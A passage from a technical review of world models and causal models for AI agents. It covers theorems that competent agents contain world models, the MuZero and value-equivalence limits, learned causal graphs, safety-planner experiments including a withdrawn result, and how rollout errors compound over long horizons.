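| 0.5 | 201 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 201 | 0.01 |
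| 0.01 | 20,626 | 0.001 |

At depth 201, the agent must estimate a 50% probability fairly precisely. But for a one-in-a-hundred event, the permitted error is as large as the probability itself, so the agent could behave as if the event never happened and still meet the theorem's conditions. For example, the theorem does not require the agent to have learned that a command wipes a database once in a hundred runs. To guarantee an estimate within 10% of that event's true probability, the agent would have to handle goals with more than 20,000 sub-goals.

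Even an agent that often fails must know transition probabilities accurately if its goals are deep enough. An agent with only a tenth of the best achievable success rate ($\delta = 0.9$) must know a fifty-fifty chance to within 0.05 if its goals run to depth 1,921. But an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even when such an agent is perfect, we can't infer anything from its policy about the size of any single transition probability. The agent has to know that a restart is more likely than waiting to revive the server, but the chances could be 90% and 80% or 3% and 2%.

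Their experiment used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on longer and longer records of random behaviour, then extracted a world model from each agent's choices. As the agents came to handle deeper goals, the world models' average error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the same rate as in the theorem. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not strictly apply to any of them. Its conditions may therefore be stricter than necessary, at least in an environment this small.

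Richens and colleagues present the result as an answer to Brooks, who held that robots could do without models. They argue that no agent can become good at a wide range of long tasks without learning a model, so developers may as well build one in. The first claim follows from the theorem, but the advice to build a model in is an engineering judgement, since an agent can also acquire one through reward.

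The model in the 2025 theorem also contains less information than the one in the 2024 theorem. It predicts what follows each of the agent's own actions, but if load and response time change in the same step, it need not show which one causes the other. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can reach every goal without knowing this, but needs it to adapt to every change in the environment. A coding agent could therefore predict the effects of its own migrations well and still make mistakes when the billing team changes how its service repeats requests.

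### Partly observed environments

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act partly at random and do not see the full state. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that chooses between the red and green buttons by tossing a coin always gets at least half the best achievable chance and reveals nothing. The error limit is also looser, at 0.076 instead of 0.051 for a failure rate of 0.04, a fifty-fifty chance and depth 201. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals, each offering a choice between just two lists, are enough for agents that do not randomise.

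The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can reach a goal without noticing. Since there is no time limit, it can press the right button and then wander at random until it has made all the attempts. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it would not need to know the hidden states. He expects that a penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false. Both conditions usually apply to coding agents, because their rewards depend on visible test results and they have limited time.

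In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav instead assume that the environment can return to its starting point, so that the same history can occur again. They prove that an agent that is optimal for a rich enough set of goals must contain a model of what it will observe, and that slightly imperfect resets add only a small error. Developers can often reset software this way by restoring a snapshot. However, the model still leaves out whatever the agent never observes.

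### Which agents the proofs apply to

All these theorems assume that the agent is broadly competent, but an agent trained on a single reward can be perfect at its task without being broadly competent. In the restart example, an agent that is rewarded for avoiding outages and can't see the load would learn to restart every server. It would do the same if restarting cut the risk from 99% to 1% instead of from 37.5% to 22.5%, so we can't tell from its behaviour which figures are true.

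A language-model agent is closer to what the theorems describe, because it accepts almost any goal stated in words. But the theorem of Richens and colleagues also requires the agent to do nearly as well as the best possible agent, or to handle very deep goals. For real software, nobody knows what the best possible agent would achieve. The theorem also assumes that the agent can return to any earlier state, because the bets involve repeating the same action many times. Deleting the only copy of a customer's data breaks this assumption, as do many of the other consequences that developers most want to foresee.

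Even where the theorems apply, they show only that the agent has the information, not that it uses it. In the server example, the agent only presses a button, while the researcher varies $r$, compares the answers and works out the 30%. Richens and colleagues say that their proof does not show that an agent plans with its model, or settle what the agent knows in any deeper sense. An agent could answer every bet about dropped constraints correctly and still drop a constraint when the owner asks for a new column.

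### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it uses what it has learned. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, here with four boxes on an eight-by-eight grid. Boxes can be pushed but not pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable many moves before the agent gets stuck. The agent learned by model-free reinforcement learning over 250 million steps, with no built-in world model or planning procedure.

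Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted whether and in which direction a box would next leave it. The probes did far better than similar ones that were given only the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and in some puzzles the agent appeared to drop a short route once it turned out to be blocked.

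A probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They built levels with a short and a long route and altered the network's activity so that it represented the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90 to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they altered, compared with about 30% for random changes of similar size. Similar changes made it push a box the long way in 56 to 81% of levels, compared with 4 to 32% for random changes. The agent's plans also became more accurate when they made it stand still for five steps before its first move.

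This agent looks ahead and acts on what it predicts, but Sokoban suits such planning unusually well. The whole board is visible, each move has only one possible result, and the network has a grid of cells that matches the board. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a small Pac-Man game and in another type of network, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment. The predictions they found concern boxes and paths, which determine whether the agent gets its reward. They did not test whether it had learned about things that don't affect its reward.

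### Learning how to find causes

Reward can also teach an agent how to discover causal links it hasn't seen before. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a network on thousands of small causal systems. Each system had five variables, one of them hidden, with random causal links between them. In every episode, the agent had four steps to gather information about a new system. Then the environment set one variable to −5, and the agent had to pick another variable, whose value became its reward. During testing, the network's weights were frozen and the systems were new, so the agent could learn about each one only from those four steps.

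One version of the agent could choose which observations to see but could not intervene. It earned more than is possible from correlations alone, but only when the variable set to −5 had causes of its own, because only then does setting a variable lead to different predictions from observing it at the same value. A version that could intervene did better still when a hidden variable influenced both the variable set to −5 and others. A third version had to predict what would have happened in the previous step under a different intervention, and it learned to account for that step's random variation. One reward-trained architecture therefore learned to handle all three of Pearl's levels in systems of five variables.

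The reward in this experiment depended on getting causal questions right. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), a review of such networks, concludes that reasoning with a model can emerge when it helps solve the training problems. If a coding agent is rewarded when the tests pass and rarely loses reward because of a wrong causal belief, its training encourages such reasoning much less.

Some agents learn causal strategies without being rewarded during training. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to imitate an expert who first experimented on five variables and then used the results to maximize one of them. Variable D never influenced variable E in the training examples, but it was the main influence on E in the test. The agent discovered this through its own experiments and earned close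 to the maximum reward.

In the example of the frog and the prize, copying an expert failed because the expert had information that the model lacked. Here the expert's knowledge comes from experiments that are part of the record, so the imitator can repeat them and observe the results. It has to run the experiments itself, because Lampinen and colleagues found that merely observing a new system was not enough.

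They also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text. The model had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture decided which object earned a reward. Given four worked examples in its prompt, it could identify the right property even when that property had never been the answer in the examples, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues argue against Pearl that text is not purely observational data, since it contains many reports, such as debugging logs, of people intervening and seeing what happened. But their test systems were small, and the agent could experiment on them without penalty. A coding agent with the same skill would have to think of trying the migration on a copy of the shop's database, and then of sending the same request twice.

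### What reward training can leave out

MuZero shows how a consequence can drop out of an agent's knowledge even if the agent has an explicit model. Its training corrects the model's predictions of reward, value and the agent's own choices. *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (2021) notes that no part of the training compares the model's internal states with anything. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes what such a model has to get right. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a value to each state, define

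$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = E_\pi\left[\,r + \gamma\, v(s')\,\right],$$

the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. A model is value-equivalent to the environment, for a given set of policies and value functions, if this calculation gives the same result in both.

Many false models pass this test. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. A model that predicts the action always leads to a state worth 5 gives the same expected value but omits the bad outcome. A wider set of value functions can expose the difference, and the 2020 paper suggests that MuZero may owe its strength to using many policies and many functions. But if double charges never affect any of the values, a model without duplicate invoices passes as well as one that predicts each of them, and training will not favour either. *A Survey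 of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this a deliberate misspecification, in which the model is correct about value even when it is wrong about what the agent would observe.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a modest smoothness assumption, reducing a variant of MuZero's training error also reduces the model's errors about the long-run value of the agent's own policy. This result does not extend to policies the agent has not followed. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 80 agents on three simple games and compared the model's predictions of total reward with the real totals. The further a policy was from the one that had collected the data, the less accurate the model became. This does less harm to MuZero's play because its search favours moves that its policy already rates highly, for which the model is more reliable.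 But a developer who wants to know what would happen if the agent did something unusual would be relying on the model where it is least accurate.

Discounting can hide even a consequence that does affect the reward, as with the delayed double charge. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a loss of 100 that comes 500 steps after an action counts as only 0.66, so the agent would accept it for an immediate gain of 1. Random variation in the rewards can also obscure such a small effect, and the agent may never learn which action caused the loss. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the same loss counts as 61. Discounting does not affect the training of a model that learns to predict the next state, since an error about an invoice counts the same whether or not the invoice will matter later. But if the agent then uses the model to maximise the same discounted reward, it may foresee the loss and still accept it.

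The shop's owner could ask for a higher $\gamma$, longer training episodes and a penalty for every double charge, but somebody would have to think of double charges before the first one happened.

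## Choosing the variables and the structure of the model

Developers who want more foresight than reward has taught an agent can train a separate predictor. They then have to decide which variables it contains and how to connect them. One option is an ordinary world model, in which a single network $f$ handles the whole state $z_t$ and the action $a_t$:

$$z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t).$$

The other is a causal model, with a small network as the mechanism for each variable:

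$$z^i_{t+1} = f_i(A_i \odot z_t) + \epsilon^i_t.$$

Here $z^i$ is the $i$-th variable, $\epsilon^i$ is random noise, and $A_i$ is a row of ones and zeros that masks every variable except the direct causes of $z^i$. An action that sets $z^i$ affects the other variables only through the links in $A$, starting at the next step.

### Untried combinations of actions

Suppose the shop's records include weeks when a migration removed the constraint and weeks when the billing team made its service retry more aggressively, but no week when both happened. An agent is now considering doing both. A single network trained on these records has never received the two actions together as input, so nothing in its training determines what it will predict for the combination.

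With separate mechanisms, the agent can combine what it learned about each one to predict what happens when the constraint is gone and retries are aggressive, even though no such week has ever occurred. From the weeks with aggressive retries, it learned how often a request is repeated, say in 80% of weeks. The mechanism for duplicate invoices has two inputs, the constraint and the repeated request. The agent has already observed repeated requests without the constraint, because requests sometimes repeat by themselves. The model therefore predicts a duplicate in 80% of weeks with aggressive retries and no constraint.

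With a separate mechanism for each variable, the data only has to cover combinations of that variable's direct causes. This helps more in larger systems, because ten variables form 45 pairs that could be set at the same time, and twenty form 190. But the data must still cover those combinations of direct causes. If no request had ever repeated while the constraint was missing, the model's prediction about duplicates would also be a guess.

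### How a model learns its graph

The developers could draw the links themselves, as in the table for the migration. In a larger system they would want to learn them from data. The method in Madapathi's experiments starts with a model in which every variable may affect every other. Each possible link has a number that determines its probability of being present, at first 88%. In each round of training, the method draws a set of links at random according to these probabilities, predicts the next state using only those links, and adjusts both the mechanisms and the probabilities. The quantity to minimise is, in simplified form,

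$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{number of links}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.005, training keeps a link whose removal would raise the error by 0.02 and drops one whose removal would raise it by 0.001. After training, the model keeps the links whose probability exceeds one half. Causes always come one time step before their effects, so the method needs no special rule against circular causation.

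*Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) used an earlier method of this kind, which decides for each pair of variables whether one is needed to predict the other. Wang, Xiao and colleagues argue that a network with all links open picks up accidental correlations and so predicts badly in states it has not seen. Their sparse model generalised well to such states in two simulated environments. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) adds that finding all the links requires data from a wide range of states. Records from a period when the constraint was always in force cannot reveal a link from the constraint to duplicate invoices. When an unrecorded confounder influenced the recorded actions, a learned link may reflect the confounder instead of an effect.

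The learned graph also helps with choosing variables. Wang and colleagues keep only the variables that actions can change, directly or indirectly, and those that alter what an action does. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that most tasks involve only a few controllable variables, and uses the reward to select a smaller set. This makes a task easier to learn, but as with MuZero, the model can leave out consequences that don't affect the reward. The larger set is safer for an agent that has to foresee harm nobody thought to penalise.

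### Seven synthetic systems

Madapathi tested whether this structure makes an agent safer, using artificial systems whose true graphs are known. Five of the systems had 10 variables and 8 to 15 links, and two had 20 variables and 56 or 66 links. Each variable's next value was a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of its causes, plus noise. The models learned from 10,000 steps, about half of which included a random intervention that set one variable.

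The planner works the same way with every model. It receives six candidate actions, simulates each for three steps, and discards any that it predicts will take a "safety variable" past a threshold. From the rest, it picks the action with the best predicted effect on a separate goal variable. If none remain, it declines to act, or "defers". A fixed rule selected the variable with the most direct and indirect causes as the safety variable, so harm usually occurs through intermediate variables, as in the shop. In a quarter of the 300 test episodes for each system, no candidate was safe, so deferring was the right answer.

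Some systems are more dangerous than others, so raw violation rates are hard to compare. Madapathi therefore places each planner's rate $v$ on a scale between two reference planners:

$$\text{excess violations} = \frac{v - v_{\text{true}}}{v_{\text{none}} - v_{\text{true}}}.$$

$v_{\text{true}}$ is the rate at which a planner that simulates with the true equations violates the safety limit, and $v_{\text{none}}$ is the rate for a planner that assumes actions change nothing. If these rates are 5% and 35% of episodes and the tested planner's rate is 12.5%, its excess is $(12.5-5)/(35-5) = 0.25$. The planner with the true equations still violates the limit in some episodes because it starts from a noisy observation and cannot predict later noise.

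Madapathi compared the causal model with three models without a causal structure: one that uses a simple network to predict transitions, a recurrent one in the style of Dreamer, and a small Transformer. Madapathi also ran each of the three with a wrapper that writes the action's value into the predicted state, so the model doesn't have to learn that setting a variable gives it that value.

| Model used by the planner | 10 variables, sets one | 10 variables, sets two | 20 variables, sets one | 20 variables, sets two |
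|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, over observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| The same with every link kept | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| The same with the true graph | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Best baseline with the wrapper | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Best baseline without it | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal, over learned variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The figures are excess violations, and lower is safer. The causal model over observed variables recovered the exact graph in all 15 runs on the 10-variable systems. On the larger systems, it missed two to four links and added no false ones. Its three-step predictions had lower error than the corresponding baseline's in all 396 paired comparisons.

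Better predictions did not always make the planner clearly safer. For actions that set one variable in a 10-variable system, the difference between 0.25 and 0.31 is within the noise, since the causal model was safer in only 8 of 15 paired runs. The difference is clearer for actions that set two variables at once, which never occurred in training. The causal model was safer than the best baseline in 13 of 15 of those runs, as expected from the argument about untried combinations. With one-variable actions, it reached its goal in 73% of episodes, where the maximum was 75%, so it was not safer because it deferred more often.

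The scale can make a planner look safer than it is. In the more dangerous 20-variable system, the causal model's planner did better than those using rival models but still broke the safety limit in 21.3% of episodes. The rate was 16.0% for a planner using the true equations and 27.3% for the planner that ignored its own actions.

### Which parts of the causal model helped

Much of the baselines' disadvantage came from how they handled actions. The wrapper reduced the best baseline's excess from 0.40 to 0.28 on two-variable actions, and developers can add it to any model if they know which variables an action sets. The causal model's excess was nearly the same whether the value was written in directly (0.25) or the mechanism had to learn to reproduce it (0.26).

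The table also shows that, with 10,000 steps of data, most of the causal model's advantage comes from removing false links from the graph. With every link kept, the model is barely safer than the best wrapped baseline on the 10-variable systems, and no safer on two-variable actions in the larger ones. With only 500 steps, training removed no links, but the causal model still had an excess of 0.29 on two-variable actions, against 0.48 for the best unwrapped baseline. Madapathi attributes this difference to the model's separate mechanisms and its handling of actions.

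Each training step also included a record of what a different action would have caused under the same noise. Training on these counterfactual pairs lowered the causal model's excess from 0.41 to 0.33 on the larger systems, but made no difference on the smaller ones and little or no difference for the baselines. Knowing the true graph helped only slightly. The remaining errors come mainly from noisy observations and imperfectly fitted mechanisms, so more work on the graph would not remove them.

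The same causal design had the worst result in the table when it had to learn its own variables. An encoder turned the observations into ten or twenty new numbers, and an action on observed variable 3 then set learned number 3, although nothing in training made the two represent the same quantity. The model could still reproduce the recorded one-step effects, but its simulations of new interventions were inaccurate, and its graph had about 8 wrong links on the smaller systems and 62 on the larger. Keeping every link reduced its excess on the smaller systems from 0.68 to 0.35, close to the best unwrapped baseline. Much of the excess therefore seems to come from pruning links between variables that don't correspond to anything an action can set.

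The test favours the causal model, as Madapathi acknowledges. The artificial systems have the same mathematical form as the model, with one mechanism per variable, effects that arrive a step later and additive noise. The model observes every variable, and its input specifies which ones each action sets. The interventions were random, so there was no confounding. None of these conditions is guaranteed for a coding agent, although database fields, configuration values and health metrics give it named variables to start from.

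### A 36-fold improvement that disappeared

The first version of Madapathi's paper made a much stronger claim. It reported safety violations in 0.5% of cases for the causal model and 18% for a Transformer, and attributed the difference to the causal part of the model. The current version withdraws that claim, after a re-run of the original experiments with the released code showed that the causal model contained no causal links.

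The error was hard to see from the structural Hamming distance, a score that counts missing, false or reversed links. The first version reported a distance of 8 for a system with 10 variables and treated it as a precise reconstruction. But the true graph had 8 links, so an empty graph would also score 8. In the re-run, the distance equalled the number of true links for every type of graph, with no variation between runs. Every link had started exactly at the threshold for being kept, and two penalties then weakened it. The mechanisms partly compensated for the weaker links, so the prediction error was never enough to offset the penalties.

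A model without links did so well because the task did not need them. Every candidate action set either the safety variable or the goal variable directly, so a planner only had to know that setting a variable to 2 makes it 2. Training had used values between −1.5 and 1.5, and the Transformer extrapolated badly to the unsafe values, which ran from 1.6 to 2.5. When Madapathi moved the unsafe values inside the training range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%. The other two baselines had no violations once the test applied the safety limit to their predicted observations instead of their internal codes.

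Anyone testing a causal model can easily guard against these mistakes. The simplest check is to count the learned links and calculate what an empty graph would score. Another is to run a planner given only the information about which variable each action sets. If it does well, the task doesn't test indirect consequences. The safety limit should apply to quantities that every model predicts, and a test of causal structure should not depend on action values outside the training data. In the first version, removing the do-operator from the model made no difference. This was a missed warning sign, because an intervention in a graph without links has no incoming links to cut.

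### Finding variables in images

A robot's camera records only pixels. Causal representation learning tries to recover underlying variables, like the position of a cup or the colour of a traffic light, from such data in a form that makes interventions meaningful. *Language Agents Meet Causality* (Gkountouras, Lindemann et al., 2024) builds on BISCUIT, a method that learns from sequences of images and the actions between them. BISCUIT assumes that each action either affects a variable or leaves it alone, and that this pattern differs from one variable to another. If toggling one traffic light changes some features of the image and moving a car changes others, the two sets of features must belong to different variables. Under these assumptions, the method provably separates the variables, but naming them takes a small set of labelled images.

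Gkountouras and colleagues connected this model to LLaMA 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The language model proposes actions in words, the causal model predicts the next state, and a rule-based program turns the prediction back into text. In the baseline, LLaMA 3 also predicts the next state itself, from a description of the environment and two relevant examples. One test environment was a small grid with cars and traffic lights:

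| Steps | Correct predictions, causal model | Correct predictions, language model | Plans that succeed, causal model | Plans that succeed, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.4% | 39.1% | – | – |
| 2 | 92.2% | 22.0% | 95% | 20% |
| 4 | 82.9% | 8.5% | 73% | 11% |
| 6 | 79.7% | 4.5% | 46% | 8% |
| 8 | 75.8% | 0.5% | 42% | 6% |

In a simulated kitchen, the causal model predicted four steps correctly in 63% of cases, compared with 11% for the language model. Its four-step plans succeeded in 44% of cases, compared with 11% for the language model's. However, the language model was better at predicting a single step when the action was picking up an object (69% against 43%). Gkountouras and colleagues suggest that their causal model does worse there because it treats an object's three coordinates as independent.

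They conclude that the causal model's advantage grows with the horizon. For predictions on the grid, its lead grows from 56 percentage points at one step to 75 at eight, but the gap in one-step accuracy is almost enough to produce this growth. If every step succeeded independently at the one-step rate, the causal model would get all eight steps right 69% of the time and the language model about 0.05% of the time, a lead of about 69 points. In planning, the lead shrinks from 75 points to 36 as the horizon grows, although the ratio of the success rates rises from about five to seven.

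The comparison also can't show that causal structure is responsible for the result, because the causal model had trained on a million images of the grid while the language model had seen two examples. Comparing the causal model with an ordinary world model trained on the same images would have been more informative, but the experiment did not include one. LLaMA 3 is also far weaker than the language models of 2026. With 1.5% of the images, the learned variables matched the true ones poorly (an average $R^2$ of about 0.6 instead of 0.99), so the method needs a great deal of data to learn accurate variables.

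### Objects as variables

Another approach divides an image into objects and describes each object with its own list of numbers, called a "slot". This produces variables without requiring labels, but *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) points out that dividing the state into objects does not show how an intervention on one object changes the others.

*Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2025) describes STICA, an agent that predicts the future of each slot, trains on these predictions, and estimates how relevant each object is to its next decision. On eight tasks in which a simulated robot drives to targets or presses buttons among obstacles, STICA scored 12.4 on average, compared with 10.2 for DreamerV3 and 8.4 and 3.7 for two other world-model agents. DreamerV3 scored higher than STICA on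 the task with the fewest objects (19.1 against 13.6). In a separate test where the agent had to push a particular object to a goal, STICA succeeded in 33% of attempts and DreamerV3 in 16%.

When Nishimoto and Matsubara removed parts of their agent, STICA, they found that the object-based world model alone brought only a marginal gain. Most of the improvement came from the networks that choose and evaluate actions, and above all from directing their attention to relevant objects. They use "causality" to mean this dependence between parts of the network, and say they don't use the word in the sense of causal inference. The benchmark also records safety failures, which they left out of their scores. STICA's results are therefore evidence for paying attention to the right objects, but provide little evidence about foreseeing consequences.

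*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to learn how objects interact by hiding some of them. During training, the model is shown one object only in the first frame and must reconstruct the rest of its path from what the other objects do. For instance, if a visible ball suddenly changes direction, the model can infer that the hidden ball hit it. On questions about videos of colliding objects, such as what would have happened without a certain object, this training raised the share of fully correct answers from 47.7% to 68.8%. With a different image encoder, the best setting raised it from 41.1% to 60.2%, but hiding too many objects lowered it to 34.1%.

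In the Push-T task, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, the same method succeeded in 88.7% of attempts, compared with 76.0% without hidden objects. DINO-WM, a world model that works on small image patches instead of objects, did slightly better at 91.3%. But the object-based model used about 1% as many input features and planned more than eight times as fast, which leaves time to compare more candidate actions. Nam and colleagues call the dependencies it learns predictive and do not claim to have identified causes.

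### Intervening in a simulator

Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, change the events themselves, whereas hiding an object changes only what the model sees. They save the full state of a simulator, run it from that state once with an action and once with a reference action (usually doing nothing), and train the model to predict the difference between the outcomes. Everything else, including the random noise, is identical in the two runs, so the difference is the effect of the action.

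Their first experiment showed that sparsity can limit how many variables a model picks without leading it to the right one. The artificial system had four objects in a ring, each affecting the next, and three irrelevant variables that were closely correlated with the action during training. A model that had to choose one variable as the action's direct target chose an irrelevant one in every test case. When training also used the variable that responded first in the paired runs, the model found the right object in 99.95% of cases. Madapathi's causal model avoided this problem because it was given the variable that each action sets.

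On the slots used by Nam and colleagues, training with paired runs gave 30% less error than hiding objects in predicting what happens next, and 12% less in predicting an action's effect. The results were mixed in a harder task, in which a robot finger pushes a block. Compared with a model that saw the same runs as separate examples, the paired method reduced the error in predicted effects by about 20% when the block's mass and friction changed, but increased the error in ordinary predictions by about half. Adding paired training to an already trained model avoided this increase and still reduced the error in predicted effects by 13%. However, when Resani and Shi added paired training to an existing planner, its success rate changed by no more than three percentage points.

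The method requires a simulator that can return to an exact earlier state. This is impossible for a robot in a real kitchen, but the shop's developers could produce such pairs from database snapshots by running the migration on only one copy.

They would also have to record events often enough. In another artificial system, Resani and Shi let several stages of cause and effect pass between observations. When the number of stages per observation rose from one to four, the accuracy score for the recovered direct links fell from 0.999 to 0.337 (out of 1), while the error in predicting the next state hardly changed. If A affects B and B affects C within one interval, the record looks the same as if A had affected both directly. A daily summary of the shop's systems could show that migrations lead to duplicate invoices without showing that the constraint comes in between, so an agent that doesn't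 know about the constraint won't think of restoring it.

Delays between an action and its visible effect cause a related difficulty. In *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) report that a model with learned links between parts of the state lost much less performance than DreamerV3 and other baselines when they added random delays to simulated control tasks. A fixed graph may also be too rigid. For example, a cup moves with a robot's gripper only after the gripper has closed on it. *WhatIf* (2026) therefore lets the action determine which links exist and how strong they are.

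### Rules written as code

Software often provides its state in a readable form, so the difficult part is finding the rules by which that state changes. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents OneLife, a system in which a language model writes these rules as short programs, each with a precondition and an effect. For example, one rule for the survival game Crafter adds one stone to the player's inventory if the player faces a stone and has a pickaxe. Each rule predicts only its own effect, so the system consists of many separate mechanisms, much like a causal model.

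An agent first explores the game for a single episode, without rewards. For every change it recorded, the language model proposes a rule, and many of these are wrong. OneLife then combines the rules that apply to a quantity $o$ and gives each a weight $\theta_i$:

$$p(o = v \mid s, a) \propto \prod_i \phi_i(o = v \mid s, a)^{\theta_i},$$

where $\phi_i$ is the probability that rule $i$ assigns to the value $v$. Training adjusts only the weights of rules that made a prediction about the quantity in question. A rule whose weight falls to zero contributes a factor of 1 to every value and so drops out.

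Khan and colleagues tested whether their model, OneLife, could pick the true next state from 7 to 11 candidates, where all the others broke the game's rules. OneLife ranked the true state first in only 18.7% of cases. Weighting the same rules by the method of PoE-World, an earlier system, gave 10.8%, and random guessing gave 8.5%. OneLife also did better than PoE-World's method in 16 of 23 types of situation.

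OneLife did better at comparing whole plans. In each of three scenarios, Khan and colleagues used it to simulate a good and a bad plan, some of them more than 30 steps long, and it scored the good plan higher every time. This is weak evidence, since guessing would get all three right one time in eight. In one scenario, the plan to attack zombies immediately earned 1.0 in the real game and 1.67 in the simulation, while the plan to make a sword first earned about 2.0 in both. The model thus greatly underestimated how much worse the immediate attack was, which would matter to an agent weighing that risk against the time saved.

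*CASSANDRA* (2026) notes that OneLife and PoE-World handle only quantities with a limited set of possible values and have not been tested in complex random environments. It also uses a language model's knowledge to suggest causal links between variables. For the shop, this could supply a link missing from the records. A language model trained on text about databases may suggest that a constraint prevents duplicate invoices before the first one appears.

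## Extending predictions over many steps

The shop's double charge comes 200 steps after the migration, so a model that predicts one step at a time needs a rollout of 200 predictions to reach it. The first prediction starts from a state the agent has observed, but each later prediction starts from the model's own previous output. If that output is slightly wrong, the next prediction starts from the wrong state, possibly one unlike anything in the training data, and adds an error of its own. Zidan and colleagues list this build-up of errors among the persistent problems of world models.

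### How fast errors can add up

Suppose that, whatever the state and action, the probability the model gives to any event at the next step is off by at most $e$. The model has the right starting state and the right rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, and the agent follows the same policy in the model as in reality. The first expected reward is then exact. The second depends on a state that the model has had to predict, so it is off by at most $e$. Each further step adds at most another $e$, so after $t$ steps the expected reward is off by at most $te$. Over $H$ steps, the error in the total is at most

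$$0 + e + 2e + \dots + (H-1)e = \frac{eH(H-1)}{2}.$$

With $e = 0.001$, this comes to about 5 out of a possible 100 at $H = 100$, and about 500 out of 1,000 at $H = 1{,}000$. A horizon ten times as long allows a hundred times the error, because there are more predictions and the later ones are less accurate.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this sum overstates the damage, since a rollout that has already gone wrong can't go wrong a second time. At step $t$, the predicted and true distributions still overlap by at least $(1-e)^t$, so the exact worst case is

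$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\left[1-(1-e)^t\right],$$

which is 4.8 for 100 steps and 368 for 1,000.

Only an unusual environment produces even that much error. In Lobel and Parr's example, one state gives a reward of 1 at every step and another gives 0. The agent actually stays in the first state forever, but in the model it moves to the second with probability $e$ at each step and never leaves. Each error therefore lowers the predicted reward from 1 to 0 at every later step, and no other error offsets it. In most environments, some errors cancel out and later events undo others.

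The reverse of this example matters more for foresight. Suppose each run of a command has a 1 in 1,000 chance of irreversibly destroying the shop's data, and the model omits this risk. The model's one-step predictions are almost perfect, but its prediction of the total reward over 1,000 runs is 368 too high. An agent that picks the plan with the highest predicted reward can fall short of the best plan by up to twice the bound, because the prediction may be too high for the chosen plan and too low for the best one.

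### Stable and chaotic systems

For quantities such as a temperature or a robot's position, the size of an error matters as well as its probability. Let $L$ be the largest factor by which one step of the real system can stretch the gap between two nearby states, and let the model add an error of at most $\varepsilon$ per step. The error $d_k$ after $k$ steps then satisfies $d_{k+1} \le L d_k + \varepsilon$. Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, work this out for a whole rollout:

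$$d_K \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{K-1}).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the largest possible errors are:

| Stretching factor $L$ | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1.0 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 1.1 | 0.016 | 1.2 | 138 |

In the first row the system is stable, and old errors fade as fast as new ones arrive. If a queue of jobs empties every night, for instance, a mistake about yesterday's backlog doesn't affect today's prediction. In the last row each error grows by up to 10% a step. In practice, an error stops growing once the prediction is no better than a random pick from the system's usual states. Li and colleagues consider $L > 1$ normal for chaotic systems and for robots that handle objects, where a slightly different grip can determine whether a cup falls.

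In a chaotic system, such as turbulent air, nearby states keep separating at this exponential rate, although the system as a whole stays within limits. Even a causal model with every arrow and equation right then fails at long range, because nobody can measure the starting state exactly. If the starting error is 0.001 and grows by 10% a step, it reaches 1 after 73 steps. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends this only to 145 steps.

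Chaos makes the details of the distant future unpredictable, but averages often remain predictable. The agent cannot foresee that a connection will time out on the eleventh day, but it can use the shop's causal model, in which requests repeat in 35% of weeks on average. If the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one repeat within ten weeks is $1 - 0.65^{10}$, or almost 99%, which is enough for the agent to reject the migration.

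### Fresh observations and short rollouts

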